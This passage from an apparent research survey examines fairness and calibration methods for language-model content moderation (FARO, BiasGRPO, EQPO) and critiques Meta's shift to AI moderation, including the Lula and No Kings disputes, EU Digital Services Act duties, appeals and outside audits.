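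Averaging the step scores also treats a decisive step the same as a passing remark. In one COMPAS case, a chain that mentioned a racial stereotype and then set it aside scored 0.7443, while a chain that used race in its conclusion scored 0.7450. A biased step also lowers the average less in a longer chain. If nine steps score 0.90 and one scores 0.40, the average is 0.85, and at τ = 0.2 a chain with all ten steps at 0.90 would get only 1.3 times as much weight as this one.

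A high score also doesn't guarantee that the model understood the post. Another example is a comment claiming that nothing is "quite as difficult as being white in this country", with disadvantages too numerous to list. The comment reads as sarcasm, but both chains treated it as literal. The chain that ended in a vote to keep the comment scored 0.94 and included praise for its "introspective" language, while the one that ended in a vote to remove it scored 0.78 and included the objection that it implied white superiority. The better-scoring chain reached the more defensible decision, but the same misreading could lead to the wrong decision on a different comment.

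### Adding fairness constraints to the reward model

Instead of training a separate judge of fairness, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add fairness conditions to the training of an ordinary reward model. Their method, FARO, starts from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, the usual formula gives the preferred answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Ordinary training raises these probabilities over the whole dataset. FARO also requires them to be similar across groups, under one of three conditions:

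- **Demographic parity:** the average probability is about the same for every group.
- **Equalized odds:** the averages are about the same after the pairs have been split by outcome.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** the averages are about the same among people who share some permitted attribute, such as age.

For two groups and the first condition, the training problem is roughly

$$\min_{\text{reward model}}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda\bigl(|q_A - q_B| - \gamma\bigr),$$

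where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the groups' average probabilities and γ is the gap the developer will tolerate. Suppose the averages are 0.80 and 0.70 and γ is 0.02. The excess is 0.08, so with λ = 5 the penalty is 0.40. As long as the gap stays too wide, the algorithm keeps raising λ, and the reward model has more to gain from closing it. With many groups, FARO compares each with one reference group, which takes nine comparisons for ten groups instead of 45. If every group is within 0.02 of the reference, any two are within 0.04 of each other.

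Choi and colleagues' equalized-odds condition differs from the usual one, which requires equal error rates across groups. They split the pairs by whether the reward model ranked them correctly, so the condition as written requires groups to have equal average confidence among correct rankings and equal average confidence among wrong ones. A reward model could satisfy it while ranking 5% of one group's pairs wrongly and 20% of another's.

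#### Does fairness pass to the trained model?

Choi and colleagues state a theorem that it does: a language model trained on a FARO reward should be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small allowance. Their argument uses a standard formula for the best model under a reward *r* and a penalty β for moving away from the starting model:

$$\pi(\text{answer}) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(\text{answer})\; e^{\,r(\text{answer})/\beta}.$$

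Larger differences in reward produce larger differences in probability. They infer from this that reducing the disparity in reward between groups must also reduce the disparity in the trained model.

That step doesn't hold in general, because the starting model may already be biased. Suppose it flags 10% of harmless posts about group A and 30% of those about group B. A reward that treats the groups identically and is neutral between flagging and not flagging leaves both rates unchanged. With β = 1, a reward that is neutral for A but scores flagging 1.35 points lower than not flagging for B reduces B's rate to 10% and closes the gap. Fair rewards may well help in most real cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this without further assumptions about the starting model.

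The proof of the reward model's guarantee also relies in part on convexity, meaning roughly that the training problem has a single valley with no separate dips. Neural networks don't meet this condition. The guarantee also includes a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving the error takes four times as many preference pairs from the group that is hardest to recruit.

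#### Results

Choi and colleagues trained FARO rewards on PRISM, a set of preferences with information about the people who gave them, and tested three small language models on BBQ. The table gives the models' bias scores on ambiguous questions, with 0 the best possible score.

| Model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
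| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case, while accuracy on these questions changed by less than two points for Gemma and Qwen and rose for Phi-3. The equalized-odds version helped least. However, the reward model picked the answers in this test, so the scores don't show whether fairness survives reinforcement learning. The test also used the original language models as the baseline. An ordinary reward model trained on PRISM would have been a better one, since some of the improvement could come from the preference data rather than the constraints.

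A second test used each FARO reward to choose among ten generated replies to prompts about many kinds of people, and a separate classifier scored the chosen replies for toxicity. Toxicity fell by a large amount for Gemma and a small amount for the other two models. Neither test involved moderating posts or checking claims.

### Fairness rewards in reinforcement learning

GRPO can use any reward, and researchers have used it to reward quite different things in the name of fairness.

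Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, rewarded neutral wording. They had language models write several thousand questions and answers about forms of discrimination common in China, such as prejudice against people from certain regions. Researchers labelled each answer neutral or discriminatory, and a classifier learned to tell them apart. The reward combines a fairness score, which is the classifier's probability that an answer is neutral, with a score for relevance, fluency and other qualities of form. Fairness counts for a third of the reward early in training and 64% near the end. An answer with 0.7 for fairness and 0.9 for form therefore earns a higher reward early on than one with 0.9 and 0.6 (0.83 against 0.70), but a slightly lower one near the end (0.77 against 0.79).

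After training, the average fairness score of Llama 3.1 rose from 0.74 to 0.93, with almost no change in fluency. Deng and Ji appear to have measured fairness with the same kind of classifier that supplied the reward, so the result mainly shows that GRPO raised the score it was meant to raise. Neutral wording is also a poor goal for a moderator, because a model can word a biased decision neutrally, for example by attaching "This post does not meet our standards" to the coming-out post.

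Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, also rewarded wording, but with finer grades of bias. They had language models pick the most and least biased sentences in sets of four, turned the choices into scores from 0 to 1, and trained a small reward model to predict them. GRPO suits this task because it doesn't need a perfect answer. If four replies to a hostile prompt score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the last still gets an advantage of 1.4 and becomes more likely.

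They trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on about 21,000 prompts. These included 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, but the model was only asked to continue them, so this did not test moderation.

| | Before training | After BiasGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of text about demographic groups (BOLD) | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity of continued web text | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Correct answers to ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 31.2% |
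| Correct answers on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 38.4% | 39.4% |

Toxicity was already low and fell further. The BBQ result is less impressive than it looks, because each question has three options and random guessing would score 33%. With eight replies per prompt instead of four, the BBQ score reached 37.8%. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, every training method they tried lowered the BBQ score. TruthfulQA is the closest test here to fact-checking, and its one-point gain amounts to eight questions out of 817.

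The reward model's accuracy is uncertain too. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with Perspective API's scores for attacks on identity, the highest of the six models compared. But Fasching and Lelkes found that Perspective relies heavily on the name of the group, so agreement with it may not show that the scores are accurate. The trained model also learned to change the subject, continuing a comment about "a jihadist in the WH" with a remark about a friend in the U.S. Army. Changing the subject may help a chatbot avoid a hostile premise, but a moderation model has to judge the comment.

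#### Rewarding correct answers for small groups

The abstract of *FairGRPO* describes a reward much closer to what moderation needs, although it was tested only on medical diagnosis. The model is rewarded for correct diagnoses, and training gives more weight to small or difficult groups of patients. *FairGRPO* reports up to 28.9% less spread in F1 scores between groups than ordinary GRPO, and an overall F1 score 3.8% higher. *EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same method under a new name.

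EQPO first calculates the ordinary GRPO advantage and then divides it by

$$T = \sqrt{N}\times\bar r,$$

where *N* is the number of cases in the group and $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. A similar factor applies to each dataset. Carried over to moderation, 10,000 comparison posts with an average reward of 0.9 would have *T* = 90, and 100 posts about a minority with an average of 0.6 would have *T* = 6. Each post about the minority would then count 15 times as much, and the group's share of the total weight would rise from 1% to 13%.

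Dai and colleagues trained two medical models on images from seven datasets and compared patients by age and sex. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| | QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO | QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO | MedGemma-4B, GRPO | MedGemma-4B, EQPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.6% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Gap in true-positive rate | 10.4 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Gap in false-positive rate | 8.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
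| Gap in precision | 16.6 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 11.7 |

Accuracy rose for both models, which supports the idea that giving small groups more weight need not hurt everyone else. The fairness results are mixed. For QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO roughly halved the gap in true-positive rates but widened the gap in precision. For MedGemma-4B, it halved the gap in precision but slightly widened the other two gaps. A platform would have to decide in advance which gap it wanted to reduce, then check that it shrank.

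EQPO can also run without demographic labels, by grouping cases on which the model succeeds and fails in similar ways. This would suit a platform that cannot record its users' religion. But the groups it found matched the actual demographic groups only loosely, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Without labels, MedGemma-4B's gap in true-positive rates rose to 11.6 points.

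Group weights can't fix an error the model makes every time. If all the sampled answers to a prompt are wrong, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero, and dividing zero by a smaller *T* still gives zero. Dai and colleagues mention this problem in ordinary GRPO on hard cases from minority groups, but EQPO's weights don't remove it. With four samples and a 60% chance that each is wrong, the samples will include both right and wrong answers 84% of the time, and the model can learn from the difference. With a 97% chance that each is wrong, this happens only 11% of the time. Overconfidence therefore makes biased errors harder to correct in training, as well as harder for reviewers to catch.

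### Which rewards fit moderation and fact-checking

| Method | What earns the reward or the extra weight | Tested on moderation or fact-checking? | Measured confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Reward Model | Reasoning without stereotypes | Moderation: Civil Comments | No |
| FARO | Matching people's preferences about equally well for each group | No | Only on census data |
| Deng and Ji | Neutral wording | No | No |
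| BiasGRPO | Less biased wording | No | No |
| EQPO | Correct answers, with more weight on small or difficult groups | No, only medical diagnosis | No |

A platform that wants equal error rates should probably start from EQPO's approach, since it is the only one in the table whose training reward depends on whether the final decision is right. The platform would need reliable labels for posts about each group. It would also need to watch for overconfidence, because a right-or-wrong reward pushes token probabilities towards 1, and extra weight on a small group could make this effect strongest for posts about that group. Surana's reweighted classifier had a similar side effect, giving very high toxicity scores to some harmless comments about minorities. For a platform that can't retrain its model, the Fairness Reward Model is the better-tested choice.

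Bias in fact-checking is harder to address with such rewards. A model that confidently rejects true claims from Serbia because it knows little about the country may still reason without stereotypes and use polite wording. Rewards for fair reasoning or neutral wording would then not penalise its errors. Rewarding correct verdicts, with more weight on neglected regions, might help, but only if the model could look up what it doesn't know.

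### Fairness and calibration in one reward

FARO comes closest to combining the two aims. Its ordinary loss uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, which favours accurate probabilities, and its constraints add fairness. Choi and colleagues tested calibration with US census data, predicting whether people had a job. With the demographic-parity condition, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.115 to 0.105, and the gap in average predictions between groups fell from 0.037 to 0.007. The change in ECE is small, and Choi and colleagues did not report it separately for each group. The test also involved no language model, so it gives no direct evidence about how confident a model would be in a flag or a verdict.

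A developer could also apply EQPO's group weights to Damani and colleagues' calibration reward. Multiplying that reward by a positive number doesn't change which stated confidence gets the highest reward, so a calibrated confidence would still be best for every group. In the earlier example, where posts about a minority made up a tenth of the data, stating a separate confidence for each group raised the average reward by only 0.0036. If each group had half the total weight, the gain would be 0.0100. The weights would have to be applied after GRPO's normalisation, as in EQPO, because normalisation cancels any factor shared by all the rewards for one prompt.

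Adding a demographic-parity constraint like FARO's could work against calibration. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of group A's pairs correctly with a confidence of 0.80, and 70% of group B's correctly with a confidence of 0.70. It is perfectly calibrated for both groups. The average probability it gives to the preferred answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for A and 0.58 for B, so it violates demographic parity by 0.10. The best way to close the gap is to rank B's pairs more accurately, but the model could also lower its confidence on A's pairs to 0.63. That would satisfy the constraint and leave every ranking unchanged, but make the model underconfident by 0.17 for A. The ordinary loss discourages this without ruling it out, so developers who use such a constraint should measure error rates and ECE for each group before and after adding it.

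## Appeals, audits and disclosure on platforms

Only the companies that build or run a model can retrain it, recalibrate it or change its cut-offs, but others can contest its decisions, test it with their own posts, or read what the company publishes about its errors. These checks matter more as platforms use language models to make decisions that people used to make. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the main example.

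### Meta's move to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would give more advanced AI systems a larger role in enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems use large language models.

The change was fast. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta's goal was 90% or more for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising the same report, dates the first half of the change to 2025.)

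Review requests used to go to a person. Most of the safeguards in earlier sections depend on sending doubtful posts to human reviewers, but a doubtful post on Facebook may now go from one model to another. If both models treat a reclaimed slur as abuse, the second will not correct the first one's mistake.

According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals and has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Models can differ greatly in which groups they over-flag, so error rates measured on Gemini may not hold for Muse Spark.

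In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and to deploy the system only when it consistently does better than current methods. Meta also evaluates "fairness", but the page doesn't define the word or give any results for it. Its results cover scams, impersonation and adult sexual solicitation, but not hate speech, where errors about identity groups are most likely.

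### What an average error rate leaves out

Meta's main evidence for its new systems is two averages from its latest tests, in which the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. The company repeated these figures in November 2026, after employees had told the Guardian that the systems were removing posts they shouldn't. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their complaint that the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff.

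Both accounts can be true. Suppose 5% of posts are in a language that reviewers find hard, and reviewers get 10% of those posts and 4% of all others wrong, for an overall error rate of 4.3%. A model that gets 15% of the posts in that language and 3.15% of the others wrong has an overall error rate of 3.74%, which is 13% lower. People posting in that language would see mistakes rise by half while Meta truthfully reported fewer mistakes overall. The same arithmetic applies to a demographic group. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the earlier ones covered about 80 languages, but this doesn't show how accurate the new systems are in each language.

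The averages also don't show how confident the system was in its decisions, so nobody outside Meta can tell how many of the remaining mistakes human review of low-confidence decisions would catch.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives an even broader average. Of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1%. The error rate stayed about the same in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

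Meta calls this figure "enforcement precision", but its denominator is all content, while precision is normally calculated over only the content that was removed. If Meta rightly removed 0.21% of all content and wrongly removed 0.09%, it would meet the 0.1% mark even though 30% of its removals were mistakes. The figure could also hide a high error rate for one group. If posts about a group make up 1% of content and Meta wrongly removes 5% of them, the overall rate is still only about 0.09% if Meta wrongly removes 0.04% of everything else. The overview has no breakdown by group or language.

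### The Lula and No Kings disputes

Two disputes in autumn 2026 drew attention to Meta's automated systems. The first began on 10 October, when the re-election campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. According to Wallace, the evidence included a comment calling Flávio a "future prisoner" that Meta's automatic translation had turned into "future president". The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

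*Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (Savarese, 2026) reports that Meta blamed several unrelated faults, including frozen view counts in more than 100 countries and an advertising tool that failed for a day. A loophole in Meta AI also stopped some users from generating images of Lula while allowing images of Bolsonaro for another day. Meta did not explain why its algorithms had recommended Bolsonaro's channels, which the court had ruled illegal.

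The court ordered equal treatment on 15 October. In its reply, Meta promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*). Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the runoff on 25 October.

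On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.5 million. The judges found that it had missed deadlines and supplied incomplete and opaque information (Maia, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições*, 2026). The judge in charge of the case also said that Meta had failed to ensure equal treatment of the campaigns (O Dia, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões nas eleições*, 2026). The ruling is poor evidence about what went wrong inside Meta's systems, because this type of case follows a summary procedure with no room for expert examination or complex technical evidence (TSE, *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, 2026).

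The second dispute concerned No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against Donald Trump. On 17 October, during a national day of action, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes. Meta first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. A day later it said that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, and that a security system had taken this activity for a bot's. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports that an automated review restored the account about an hour later, although the organisers waited longer to get back in. If Meta's explanation is right, the system suspended the account without checking whether any post broke a rule.

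The public record does not show that either dispute came from confident misclassifications by a language model. The mistranslation is the closest case, and a translation model could easily make that mistake because "future president" is a much more common phrase in a campaign. But mistranslating a comment is different from deciding that it breaks the rules. To show a confident misclassification, Meta would have to release the model's labels and scores for the restricted posts, the cut-off it used, and the scores of similar posts from the other side.

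Both cases still show that bad timing can make a mistake more harmful. No Kings was offline for only ninety minutes, but this was at the height of the protests.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must usually give the user its reasons. The explanation must include the facts and the rule the platform relied on, any use of automated tools in the decision, and how the user can contest it.

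Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also contest a decision to leave it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The wording still lets a model recommend an outcome for a person to approve. A reviewer who sees that recommendation may simply accept it, especially when unsure, as people often did in the experiments on AI advice.

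If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user go to an independent dispute body. According to Zahn (2026, *Instagram*), the platform bears the cost, the user pays at most a small fee, and Meta has to cooperate. But the body's decision does not bind the platform.

Some users say platforms have not given them what the law requires. October Gallery's *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* describes a complaint to Spain's regulator on behalf of the artist Shapiro. According to the complaint, Meta's notice did not mention any of the conduct that usually leads to such suspensions, and the one-click appeal gave her no chance to explain herself. Meta permanently deleted the account the next day.

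In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal and has nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for fraud, rejected her appeal after a week and told her she could not request another review. Constantin describes the appeal as automated, while Meta says that people make the final decision when it disables an account. If no person took part, the appeal would have broken the rule in Article 20. Meta also says that its older tools, not the new ones, banned the five accounts in the New York Times report that Constantin draws on, so Hanson’s case is weak evidence about language models.

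#### Published error rates

Article 15 of the Act also requires platforms to report at least once a year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report twice a year and to break the accuracy figures down by official language of the member states. Facebook and Instagram both qualify as very large platforms.

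A breakdown by language improves on a worldwide average because it could show whether a tool that works in English fails in Polish. But the law requires error rates only for the official languages of member states, which don't include Arabic. It also doesn't require error rates by demographic group.

EU law doesn't require platforms to break down moderation errors by the model's confidence. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, which records whether a decision was automated but has no field for the model's confidence score. Researchers can therefore count automated removals but can't tell which were borderline.

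Very large platforms must also assess risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, and pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor could use these duties to ask for error rates by group, but the Act doesn't require the platform to publish them.

### Errors that nobody contests

An appeal can catch an error that a confidence cut-off can't, because the writer of a post like the coming-out example can appeal regardless of the model's confidence score. This only helps if the writer knows about the decision, thinks it is worth contesting, and gets a reviewer who doesn't repeat the model's mistake.

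People in some groups may appeal less, perhaps because they write in a poorly supported language or because earlier appeals failed. In the invented example of a platform with a cut-off of 0.9, the model wrongly removed 50 posts about group A and 150 about group B. If 40% of the writers appeal in group A's case and 10% in group B's, and reviewers restore 80% of the appealed posts in both cases, 16 of the 50 posts about group A return to the platform, compared with 12 of the 150 about group B.

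| | Posts about A | Posts about B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 50 | 150 |
| Appealed | 20 | 15 |
| Restored | 16 | 12 |
| Still down | 34 | 138 |

B had three times as many wrongful removals as A before the appeals and has four times as many afterwards. Anyone who used successful appeals to measure errors would conclude that the platform makes more mistakes about A. The share of appeals that succeed also fails to show the difference, because it is 80% for both groups. If the platform trains its next model on appeal decisions, as Meta has reportedly done, the training data will contain more corrections for A than for B.

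Missed attacks are harder still to correct through appeals, because the writer of an abusive post has no reason to contest a decision to leave it up. The target or a bystander has to report the post, then appeal if the platform does nothing. People who receive a lot of abuse would have to do this repeatedly. Fact-checking errors can also go unappealed when a chatbot such as Grok answers a user directly, because the author of a true post may never learn that the chatbot labeled it false.

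*Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the civil-society network APC, argues that smaller safety teams will hurt users in the Global South most, partly because platforms already answer appeals there slowly or inadequately. It gives no error rates to support this, but the table shows how the harm could occur even if reviewers judged every appeal equally well.

### Outside audits and calls for disclosure

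Outsiders can also test a platform without waiting for complaints. Before Brazil's election, Amnesty International submitted 15 advertisements in Portuguese to Facebook and stopped them from going live (*Brazil*, 2026). Meta's system missed more than half of those that contained election disinformation.

The test is good evidence that such ads could get through, but it is too small to estimate how often. Even if all 15 ads contained disinformation, eight misses would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 27% to 79%. An auditor comparing groups would need far more posts, nearly 600 harmless ones about each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 2% and 5%. Academic audits of commercial moderation services can reach such numbers because the services accept text in bulk, but a tester who posts on Facebook sees only whether a post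 stays up, not its moderation score.

Reported takedowns are easy to count, but the count doesn't show how often moderation is wrong. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Meta may have made more mistakes, but more people may also have learned where to report takedowns, and some of the takedowns may have been correct.

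In 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took public comments on language models in moderation. One was *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), from CyberWell, a non-profit that works against online antisemitism. CyberWell sees possible benefits, such as better explanations to users and more time for reviewers to spend on hard cases. Its main concern is that models may miss context. For example, one Instagram video celebrated the Holocaust with the text "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A model that misses the code could clear the post with high confidence. CyberWell also wants platforms to moderate usernames and audio as carefully as posts, and to treat accounts with large followings like any other.

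The board is also reviewing, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts. Its policy recommendations do not bind the company. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of them and had committed to carrying out, or at least exploring whether it could carry out, 80%.

Writing for EFF, York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that accountability must keep pace with automation. Under the more specific Santa Clara Principles, which EFF and other groups revised in 2021, companies should publish accuracy rates for automated moderation, including differences between languages and types of content, and say whether users can get a human review. The principles cover more languages than the EU's rules, which are limited to official ones, but neither includes error rates by demographic group.

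Platforms could measure those rates without waiting for appeals. In the invented example, a random sample of 100 automatic removals about each group would contain about 5 mistakes for A and 30 for B. Having people review those 200 posts would be enough to reveal the difference, if the reviewers could recognise harmless posts about B and did not see the model's label first. A sample of posts the model had cleared would have to be larger, because attacks are rare among them.
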